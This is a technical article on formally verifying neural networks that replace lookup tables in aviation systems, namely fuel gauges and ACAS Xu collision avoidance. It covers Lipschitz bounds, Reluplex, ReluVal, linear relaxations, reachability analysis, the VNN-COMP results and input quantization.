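Interval arithmetic bounds the output over a whole cell at once. Another approach evaluates the network only at the corners of each cell, then calculates a bound on how far the output can move between them. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on fuel systems at the aerospace company Goodrich, developed such a method to get neural networks approved for civil aircraft. He described it in a patent filed in 1999, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, and in a series of papers. In the first paper, *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001), he identifies overtraining as the danger. An overtrained network fits its training points closely but may give poor outputs elsewhere, as the tank network does at 3.5 metres.

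### Replacing a lookup table

Fuel gauges have traditionally used lookup tables. In one of the patent's examples, the table takes three numbers that describe the plane of the fuel's surface and gives the quantity of fuel in the tank. The software interpolates between entries. With 20 values per input, a table with three inputs has 8,000 entries, and one with five has 3.2 million. A network with 20 hidden neurons stores 101 numbers for three inputs and 141 for five.

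Zakrzewski argues that only the training of a network is unpredictable. Once the weights are fixed, the network is as deterministic as a table. The difference that matters for certification is that an inspector can read a table's limits directly from its entries, but not a network's from its weights. An interpolated value in a table never leaves the range of the entries at the corners of its cell. If a calculation can supply the network's limits, Zakrzewski concludes, certifying the network is no harder than certifying the table.

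The table also serves as the specification. The network passes if its output stays within a tolerance of the interpolated table value throughout the table's range. Table software normally moves any input outside that range to a nearby point inside it, and the network's software can do the same.

### From the nodes to the points between them

Let f be the table and g the network, with Lipschitz constants Kf and Kg. The verifier evaluates both at every node of a grid. For an input x within distance r of a node v, the error can grow only as fast as the two functions can move apart:

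|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(v)| + |g(v) − f(v)| + |f(v) − f(x)| ≤ |g(v) − f(v)| + (Kf + Kg)r

Suppose the error at the nodes is at most 0.05, the constants add up to 4, and every input lies within 0.05 of a node. The error is then at most 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.25 everywhere. The gaps between nodes account for 0.20 of this limit, so halving the grid spacing lowers it to 0.15.

The method exposes the spike in the tank network. The table of recorded levels has f(x) = x, so Kf is 1, and the network's steepest slope is 41. The error is zero at all eleven nodes, but a level can be up to 0.5 metres from the nearest node, so the proved limit is (1 + 41) × 0.5 = 21 litres per second, compared with a true maximum error of 20.

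Zakrzewski's formula bounds the network's output within a cell by averaging the upper and lower limits that each corner sets. The result is the mean corner value plus or minus Kg times D, where D is the greatest average distance from a point in the cell to its corners. With one input, these bounds are the values at which the steepest possible lines from the two ends cross. With three inputs and equal grid steps, D is 1.12 steps, while the greatest distance from any point to its nearest corner is 0.87 steps, so averaging gives tighter limits than using the nearest corner alone only when the corner values differ enough.

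### Using the slopes at the nodes

The allowance (Kf + Kg)r assumes that the table and the network move in opposite directions, each at its steepest slope. A network that imitates its table well has nearly the same slope as the table, so the error changes slowly. Zakrzewski therefore also calculates the gradients of both functions at the nodes, meaning their slopes in each input direction. The gradients have Lipschitz constants of their own, K′f and K′g, which limit how quickly the slopes can change. On the straight line from a node to a point at distance r,

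error at the point ≤ error at the node + s·r + ½(K′f + K′g)r²

where s is the slope of the error at the node in the direction of the point. A similar formula gives the lower limit. If s is at most 0.2 and the gradient constants add up to 8, the earlier example gives 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.07 instead of 0.25. An acceptance test with a tolerance of 0.1 would reject the network on the first calculation and accept it on the second, with the same grid.

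The tighter formula requires smooth functions. An interpolated table has kinks where its cells meet, so the test grid must include the table's grid lines. Zakrzewski's networks use the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent as activation functions, and both are smooth. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at each bend, so its gradient generally has no Lipschitz constant, and only the first formula applies.

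### Calculating a Lipschitz constant from the weights

For a network with one hidden layer, the calculation follows a change in the input through each neuron. If the input moves by a distance d, the weighted sum in neuron k changes by at most ‖wₖ‖d, where ‖wₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared input weights. The activation function multiplies this by at most its steepest slope a, which is 1 for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the logistic function. Multiplying by the size of the output weight vₖ and adding up the neurons gives

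Kg = a(|v₁|‖w₁‖ + |v₂|‖w₂‖ + …).

For the tank network this is 1 + 40 + 80 + 40 = 161, nearly four times the true value of 41. With the smaller spike, the formula gives 17, which yields an error limit of 9 on the whole-metre grid, although the true error never exceeds 2. The formula overestimates because it adds the sizes of terms that partly cancel, much as interval arithmetic does.

Zakrzewski suggests calculating a separate constant for each cell, because most neurons do not reach their steepest slope within a given cell. Below 3 metres, three of the tank network's four neurons are inactive and the constant falls to 1, the true slope. Above 4 metres, all four are active, so the formula still gives 161 for the original spike, although the true slope is again 1.

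For deeper networks, the usual upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any change in its input. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain why this product is often far too large. It is exact only if the change each layer stretches most, after passing through the activation functions, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each norm is 10, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together do not stretch any change in the input.

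If each layer has a single dominant direction and these directions are random, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer. With five linear layers and four activation layers between them, the total factor is about 100. Scaman and Virmaux regard this as the largest improvement a more careful method could achieve, since the directions in trained networks are not independent.

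They also prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Their method, SeqLip, searches for the worst combination of activation slopes between each pair of consecutive layers. It can try every combination when the layers have up to about 20 neurons. For larger layers it uses a greedy search, which came within 1 per cent of the exact optimum wherever they could check. But if the search misses the maximum, the constant may be too low, and an error limit based on it is not a formal bound.

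Later methods aim for tighter constants that are still proven. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) restricts the calculation to a small region, which suits a grid because each cell needs only its own constant. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) obtains tighter global constants partly by weighting each coordinate separately when measuring distance.

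### The size of the grid

Even with a good constant, the exponential growth of the grid limits the method to a few inputs. In *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004), a European patent application, he works out the cost for 20 intervals per input, assuming a computer that checks 20 million points per second:

| Inputs | Grid nodes | Time to check them |
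|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | about 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

With twenty inputs, halving the first formula's allowance for the gaps between test points would multiply the number of cells by about a million. Networks that receive past readings as well as current ones quickly reach twenty inputs, because each past reading is another input.

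The method remained feasible for fuel gauging, where grids typically had one to ten million nodes. In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) extended it to networks built from polynomials and reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a software tool based on the method.

### When the truth is known only through a simulation

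Some fuel-gauge networks estimate the mass of fuel directly from sensor signals, such as pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse. These signals depend on one another, so the readings that can occur fill only an irregular part of the box defined by each signal's range. Because of noise, tanks holding different amounts of fuel can also produce the same readings, so there is no single correct output to compare with the network's.

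Engineers have a forward model, a simulation that calculates the sensor readings from the state of the tank. The state might consist of two angles for the aircraft's attitude, the height of the fuel surface, the temperature and the acceleration. These can vary independently, so the possible states form a box. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) poses the verification problem over this box. If ψ(x) is the vector of noise-free readings in state x and φ(x) is the true fuel quantity, the verifier compares the network's estimate g(ψ(x)) with φ(x) on a grid of states. The Lipschitz constant of the combined function g(ψ(x)) is at most Kg × Kψ.

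If noise moves the vector of readings by at most z, it moves the network's estimate by at most Kg × z, so this amount is added to the error limit. With Kg = 3 and z = 0.01, the added amount is 0.03, and a finer grid cannot remove it.

The proof covers only the simulated tank, so Zakrzewski suggests widening the noise limits to allow for any mismatch with the real tank. He accepts that the authorities may need to certify the simulation and the sensors as well. He also assumes exact arithmetic and leaves rounding errors to the certification process.

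### Random points instead of a grid

*Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) replaces the grid with randomly drawn test points. The network fails if its error exceeds the tolerance at any point. If it passes at every point, the test gives a statistical upper bound on the probability of excessive error. The number of points needed does not depend on the number of network inputs. Zakrzewski calculates that about 2 × 10¹⁰ points would show, with very high confidence, that this probability is below 10⁻⁹. At a microsecond per point, one processor would finish in less than six hours.

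This approach no longer guarantees that the error stays within the tolerance, as the patent application acknowledges. If a spike fills one part in 10¹¹ of the input range, 2 × 10¹⁰ evenly distributed random points have about an 80 per cent chance of missing it, however high it is. The grid method cannot miss such a spike, because the spike's steep sides raise the Lipschitz constant.

Zakrzewski replies that the simulation already differs from the real aircraft by an amount that engineers know only statistically, so a further uncertainty of 10⁻⁹ differs only in degree. This argument is reasonable for overall reliability but weaker for a defect tied to particular flight conditions, because an aircraft may stay in those conditions for many consecutive readings. Zakrzewski himself warns against treating successive failures as independent.

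The probability also depends on an assumed distribution of inputs. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) object that the safety claim no longer holds if this distribution is even slightly wrong.

### A later fuel gauge, checked by optimisation

Sidrane and colleagues returned to the fuel gauge with a different method. Their forward model, adapted from Zakrzewski's work, uses the fuel mass, the aircraft's roll and pitch, and the surrounding air pressure to produce noisy readings from nine pressure sensors and three acceleration measurements. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 neurons estimates the fuel mass from these twelve readings. Each estimate takes about six millionths of a second, compared with 26 seconds for a statistical sampling method that was also less accurate overall.

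The verifier searches for the state and noise that make the error largest. It encloses each curved function in the forward model between upper and lower limits made of straight pieces. It then combines these limits with the network in one mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The limits enclose every reading the forward model can produce, so the program's maximum is a formal bound on the error. The solver handles the noise and the network without a grid.

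This case study still used a grid, however, because no formula gives the height of the fuel above each sensor. The model takes the height from tables computed from a design model of the tank, which divide volume, pitch and roll into 7,488 cells. Enclosing the functions separately for each cell would have taken several minutes per cell and days in total, so the researchers built the enclosure once for the whole range and reused it. They also sampled each cell and limited the solver's search to errors larger than the largest one sampled, which saved up to 16 per cent of the time.

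The full run took 1.52 hours on machines with 148 processor cores. The reported average of 0.731 seconds per cell is the elapsed time divided by the number of cells, so the average computing work per cell was up to about 108 core-seconds.

Most cells had a maximum error of 5 to 10 per cent, and the worst reached about 15 per cent. To check whether the enclosure had inflated these figures, Sidrane and colleagues ran the solver's worst points through the original forward model and the network. The resulting errors were close to the proved limits, so the large errors were real. Random sampling, with 63,000 samples for each range of fuel mass, gave clearly smaller maximum errors, so an acceptance test based on those samples could have wrongly accepted the network. The highest errors clustered at one combination of roll and pitch, where the researchers suggest adding training data.

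The bound covers noise of up to three standard deviations in each of the twelve readings. All twelve stay within that limit 96.81 per cent of the time, and the bound does not apply to the remaining 3.19 per cent. If a gauge takes ten sets of readings per second and the noise is independent from one set to the next, a set falls outside the limit about every three seconds. Wider noise limits would cover more sets but could raise the proved error.

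Sidrane and colleagues could not directly compare their bounds with those from Zakrzewski's deterministic method, which measures error against a table instead of the original forward model. They say his method is limited to one hidden layer, although Zakrzewski says his derivations extend easily to more. In deep networks, the looseness of layer-by-layer constants would probably be the greater obstacle. The optimisation method slows down when the forward model multiplies more variables together, and it cannot handle networks with a million or more parameters.

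## Collision-avoidance networks: proving behaviour between the entries of a table

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, relies on a table that gives a score for each possible turn at discrete values of distance, angle and speed. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers with little memory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes in total. The networks also produce scores for every combination of values between the table's entries. Researchers have tested verifiers on these networks since then.

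### From a table to 45 networks

Engineers compute tables of this kind by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer describe the procedure for two simplified systems of their own. Every score Q(s, a), for giving advisory a in encounter s, starts at zero. The program then updates all the scores repeatedly:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is a reward that penalises near collisions and unnecessary alerts, T is the probability that encounter s′ follows one second later, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The maximum is over the advisories a′ available at the next step.

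Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

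Developers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this testing insufficient and wrote ten properties to prove. Property 3 concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed, and requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict". Property 8 applies when the aircraft will stay separated in height for a long time, the previous advisory was "weak left", and the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. The network must either advise "clear of conflict" or repeat "weak left".

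Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the allowed input range by volume. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when the aircraft are well separated in height, covers the whole range of all five inputs.

### Reluplex: searching over which ReLUs are on

Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, a network is a single linear formula, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input breaks the specification. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the verifier Reluplex delays fixing them for as long as possible.

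Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. The simplex method starts with trial values for all variables, then repeatedly corrects a variable that lies outside its limits while keeping every equation true. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

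Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two ReLUs, whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low:

1. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises the first ReLU's "after" value to 0.5.
2. That ReLU's "before" value is still 0, so the pair disagrees. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
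3. The "before" value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0.

Reluplex can find a solution without splitting any ReLU into "on" and "off" cases. It splits a ReLU only after repairing its input-output pair five times. Each split narrows the limits on other neurons, which often fixes them as on or off too. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs frequently fixed all the rest. If a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the split that caused it, then undoes that split and every later one.

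General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave six programs eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Of the other four solvers, two answered two queries each and two answered none.

No method is likely to be fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) gives 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for all n clauses and add up the results. The puzzle has a solution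 exactly when the sum can reach n, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

The inputs must be restricted to 0 (false) and 1 (true), but an error in the published proof also allows values such as 0.5. The proof requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, and this expression is 0 at x = 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 instead fixes the error, because for x between 0 and 1 that expression is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

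### ReluVal: formulas in place of numbers

In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) returned to interval arithmetic and made it precise enough for these networks. Their verifier, ReluVal, stores each neuron's lower and upper limits as linear formulas in the network's inputs and converts them to numbers only when necessary.

On the spike network between x = 0.6 and x = 1, these formulas add up to exactly 0, as they did in affine arithmetic. Plain intervals gave limits of −8 and 8.

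When a ReLU is undecided, meaning its input may be positive or negative, ReluVal sets the lower limit to 0. If the upper formula can also be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its highest value, which no longer depends on x. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, all three ReLUs are undecided, so ReluVal's limits are −10 and 10, no better than plain intervals.

ReluVal therefore halves the input range wherever the limits are too wide. To prove that the output never exceeds 2, it would proceed as follows:

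| Region of x | Undecided ReLUs | Limits on the output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 | [−10, 10] | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | [0, 1] | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | [−4, 5] | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 | [−1.5, 2.5] | split |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | [0, 0] | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 1 | [−0.25, 1.25] | proved |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0 | [0, 0] | proved |

This procedure is branch and bound, which ends when the verifier has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. ReluVal looks for counterexamples by running the network at the midpoint of each region where it cannot yet prove the property.

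With five inputs, the verifier must also choose which input's range to halve. ReluVal bounds the output's slope with respect to each input, multiplies that bound by the width of the input's range, and halves the range with the largest product. If the slope for an input cannot change sign within the region, the extreme outputs occur at the ends of that input's range, so ReluVal checks only those two values and never needs to split the range.

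Wang and colleagues proved that the excess width of the limits shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells. But an image has hundreds of inputs, too many to divide the input region into small cells. On a network for handwritten digits, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by at most 1 unit. At 2 units it proved 721, and beyond that the share fell quickly.

### Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation

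ReluVal loses information at an undecided ReLU because it replaces a formula with a constant. The methods DeepPoly and CROWN keep a sloping line instead. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. Its output then satisfies three inequalities:

- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the approximation is called the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u.

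A linear program can use all three inequalities but becomes slow for large networks. DeepPoly and CROWN use the upper line and only one lower line, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. They work backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its weight, until only the network's inputs remain.

For the spike network over the range from 0 to 1, the upper lines of the three ReLUs are 0.6x, 0.5x and 0.4x. The middle ReLU has a negative output weight, so the upper limit on the output uses its lower line:

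10(0.6x) − 20α(x − 0.5) + 10(0.4x) = 10x − 20α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 or α = 1, this expression reaches 10 somewhere in the range. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the limit is 5 everywhere. A version of CROWN called α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent. Slopes of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the third give a lower limit of −4. The resulting range, [−4, 5], is less than half as wide as the one from plain intervals but still does not prove the limit of 2.

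One split is enough. The verifier separates the case in which the middle ReLU is off (x up to 0.5) from the case in which it is on (x from 0.5). In the "off" case the third ReLU is off as well, and the upper line of the first one is now 0.2x, so the output is at most 2x, which reaches 1 at x = 0.5. In the "on" case only the third ReLU remains undecided, and its upper line is 0.8(x − 0.5). The output is then at most

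10(x − 0.4) − 20(x − 0.5) + 8(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x,

which is again at most 1. The lower limit is 0 in both cases. Linear bounds with one split thus give the exact range [0, 1], which no number of plain interval cells could prove.

In this example, splitting a ReLU is the same as splitting the input, because there is only one input. In larger networks the two differ. Halving input ranges works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. For images, splitting ReLUs is usually better, because many of them are already fixed on or off within a small neighbourhood. Splitting ReLUs also ends after finitely many steps, because there are finitely many on-off patterns, but it may take impractically long.

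### What the verifiers found

The table lists the ten properties in plain words, the verdicts Katz and colleagues obtained with Reluplex, and the run times Wang and colleagues later measured for both programs.

| Property | Networks | Verdict from Reluplex | Reluplex time | ReluVal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | over 123 h | 4.1 h |
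| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 34.3 h | 32.6 h |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 9.7 h | 5.3 h |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.9 h | 7 min |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 6.4 h | 4 min |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 61.2 h | 47 s |
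| 7. Large height separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | over 24 h | 2.6 h |
| 8. Large height separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 12.0 h | 40 s |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 32.3 h | 4.3 h |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 6.6 h | 11 s |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but such averages depend heavily on a few extreme cases. The total time for all ten properties fell from over 313 hours to 49, a factor of at least six. This overall speedup was much smaller than the average because property 2 took almost as long as before. ReluVal can also divide its regions among many processor cores, which is difficult for Reluplex, so some of the gain may come from using more hardware.

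Reluplex found a violation of property 8 at an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. They decided, however, that property 2 was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. An acceptance test that applied property 2 literally would therefore have rejected nearly all the networks the property covers for behaviour the developers considered acceptable.

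Wang and colleagues found that two of the 35 violations were false results caused by rounding errors in Reluplex. They left those networks out of their own comparison for property 2, which covers 34 networks.

They also compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack on 40 cases known to contain a violation. The attack follows the network's gradients from random starting points towards a violation, but it cannot prove that violations are absent. It found violations in 6 cases with 10 starting points and in 24 with 50, so an acceptance test that relied on the attack with 50 starting points would have wrongly passed the other 16. ReluVal found violations in all 40.

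ReluVal can also keep splitting after it finds a violation, to show where the network is still safe. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs, let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet, and required the network to output "strong right". ReluVal proved this up to about 6,402 feet and found violations beyond that distance. A designer could use such a result to decide where to restrict the network.

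### From single advisories to whole encounters

Even if a network meets all ten properties, aircraft following its advice may still collide. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at at least about 1,940 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting, too late for any turn to help much. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties sanity checks, and point out that safety over time also depends on how the aircraft move after each advisory.

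They therefore combined a verifier with a reachability analysis, which calculates every situation that can follow from a given starting point. ACAS Xu was not publicly available, so they built two similar systems: VerticalCAS, which issues advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which issues advisories to turn. The VerticalCAS networks reduced a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes and matched its advisories 94.9 per cent of the time. The HorizontalCAS networks matched theirs 97.9 per cent of the time. The networks therefore could not be proved to always match their tables, but the disagreements might still be harmless.

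The analysis starts from every situation in which the system could first detect an intruder:

1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give somewhere inside it.
3. Assume that the network may give any of these advisories anywhere in the cell, and calculate where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps with those positions as reachable, and repeat from there.

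The analysis fails if it reaches a near collision, meaning a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It succeeds if the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, since no new situations can arise after that. Steps 3 and 4 include situations that cannot occur, so a failure may be a false alarm, but a success is still a proof.

VerticalCAS needed 653,600 cells and 52.5 million ReluVal queries, which took 5.5 hours of processor time. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds at once with a fixed acceleration. Under these assumptions, the aircraft are always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The reachable set settles 29 seconds later, so the result also covers aircraft that stay close together afterwards.

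Julian and Kochenderfer next relaxed the assumptions one at a time. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. At 6 feet per second squared, the separation fell to 12 feet and the proof failed. A three-second delay in the pilot's response also made near collisions reachable. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent, but a pilot still following an older instruction climbs past the intruder. The network then reverses its advice, and the late pilot follows the wrong instruction again. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof.

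HorizontalCAS was harder because turning aircraft follow curved paths. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. It assumed that the system's own aircraft flies at a fixed 200 feet per second, and that the intruder flies at a fixed 185 feet per second and never turns. The proved separation was 1,046 feet.

This proof failed when the turn rates were relaxed even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks, which alerted more often but stayed provably safe when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when the intruder was as fast as the system's own aircraft, because the intruder could then chase that aircraft into a near collision. They also could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5 per cent, because many cells then allowed both "strong left"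 and "strong right", and the analysis had to assume that the advice might keep alternating.

Some of these assumptions are stricter than those used to design the tables, which allowed the intruder to turn by up to 1 degree per second or to change its climb rate. The designers could weight unlikely manoeuvres by their probability, whereas a proof must cover every manoeuvre it allows. The HorizontalCAS result therefore holds only for an intruder that flies perfectly straight, which is far from a guarantee for real traffic. It also does not extend to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for which Bak and Tran later found collisions.

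### The scale of current verifiers

Researchers compare verification programs each year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 programs and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

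The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and branch and bound on graphics processors. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines similar methods, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

The original ACAS Xu properties are still in the competition, as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. When Katz and colleagues introduced them, they took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Other networks in the competition are much larger:

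| Problem set | Parameters per network | Varying inputs | Region to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within fixed limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | from a tiny part to the whole range |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | surroundings of one image |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | surroundings of one image |
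| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | one image with 1 or more pixels changed |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the region also matters. In some of the VGG-16 problems, for instance, only a single pixel changes. Networks with a specification for every possible state are mostly small. An exception is a set of specially structured networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

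Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per case, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided, or 5 per cent. The share ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the networks. For the network with 14.3 per cent undecided, the verifier proved 60.3 per cent of cases robust, so the true share could be between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. A test that counts undecided cases as failures might therefore wrongly reject up to one case in seven for that network.

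These networks are easier to verify than ordinary ones because of their training, so 5 per cent is probably too optimistic for networks in general. The competition's own problems, by contrast, are biased towards harder cases, because for several image sets the people who set the problems removed cases that a basic linear-bound method could already prove. A program's success rate in the competition therefore does not indicate how often it would succeed on a typical network.

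How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function, as with the two versions of the spike network. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to leave more of its ReLUs undecided without changing its outputs. The competition uses it to make old problems, including some from ACAS Xu, hard again.

Verifiers may themselves contain mistakes, and nobody knows the right answers to hard problems in advance, so some problem sets are built with known answers. One turns 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT puzzles into networks, much as in the proof by Katz and colleagues. Another hides counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so a verifier that claims a proof there is wrong. SobolBox, a program in the competition, does not aim for proof. It samples the network and may report that a specification holds if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound.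 An assessor who receives a verdict of "verified" needs to know whether the program that produced it aims for proof.

A newer type of problem involves comparing two inputs. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the allowed range, give similar scores. This requires two copies of the network, and so twice as many ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks. The competition's standard file format could not express such specifications directly until 2026. The organisers have added two sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems that use the new version.

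## Removing the gaps: rounded inputs and fallback tables

Verifiers such as ReluVal bound a trained network's outputs inside the gaps. When a network replaces a table, engineers can also change the system around it. They can round every input to a value that has an entry in the table, so that no input falls into a gap. They can also keep the table's entries for regions where a verifier cannot prove that the network matches them.

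### Rounding each input to the grid

Jia and Rinard, in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of the network. If an input x has grid values that start at b and lie a distance s apart, the rounded value is

q(x) = s · round((x − b)/s) + b

where "round" gives the nearest whole number. If the grid values are unevenly spaced, the step picks the nearest one from a list. The system then computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x), so the network f receives only grid points. To check a specification, a program runs the network on every grid point to which an allowed input can round.

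Rounding to whole metres makes the original tank network safe, and eleven runs of the network prove that the pump never exceeds 12 litres per second. The formula does not limit readings outside the range, so the software must also move them back into it. Picking the nearest value from a list does this automatically.

Jia and Rinard tested the method on collision avoidance. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks could not release their training data for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard extended the open-source HorizontalCAS table to five inputs and trained new networks on it. The table has 32 distances, 41 directions to the intruder, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, so each network has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible rounded inputs. They trained networks of two sizes and checked property 9, which requires "strong left" when an intruder is near, even if the previous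 advisory was "weak right":

| | 5 hidden layers of 50 neurons | 7 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Running the 60 grid points inside property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal used several processor cores and the grid check used one, yet for the larger network the check of 60 points was tens of thousands of times faster. The comparison is not entirely fair to ReluVal, because it proves the property for the network without rounding, at every input in the region, while the grid check covers only the system with rounding. But one run over all the grid points is enough to check any number of properties.

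The 60 points are probably too few. Property 9 covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the 60 points are the grid points within its limits. But a direction of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside those limits. Under Jia and Rinard's definition, the check must include every point that an input in the region can round to, which adds at least 30 more. Running them takes almost no time, and omitting them could lead to a false admission.

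Unlike most verifiers, the grid check also accounts for every floating-point rounding error, because it can run the same software that will run on the aircraft. It works for any type of network, and rounding the inputs adds only about 2 per cent to the running time.

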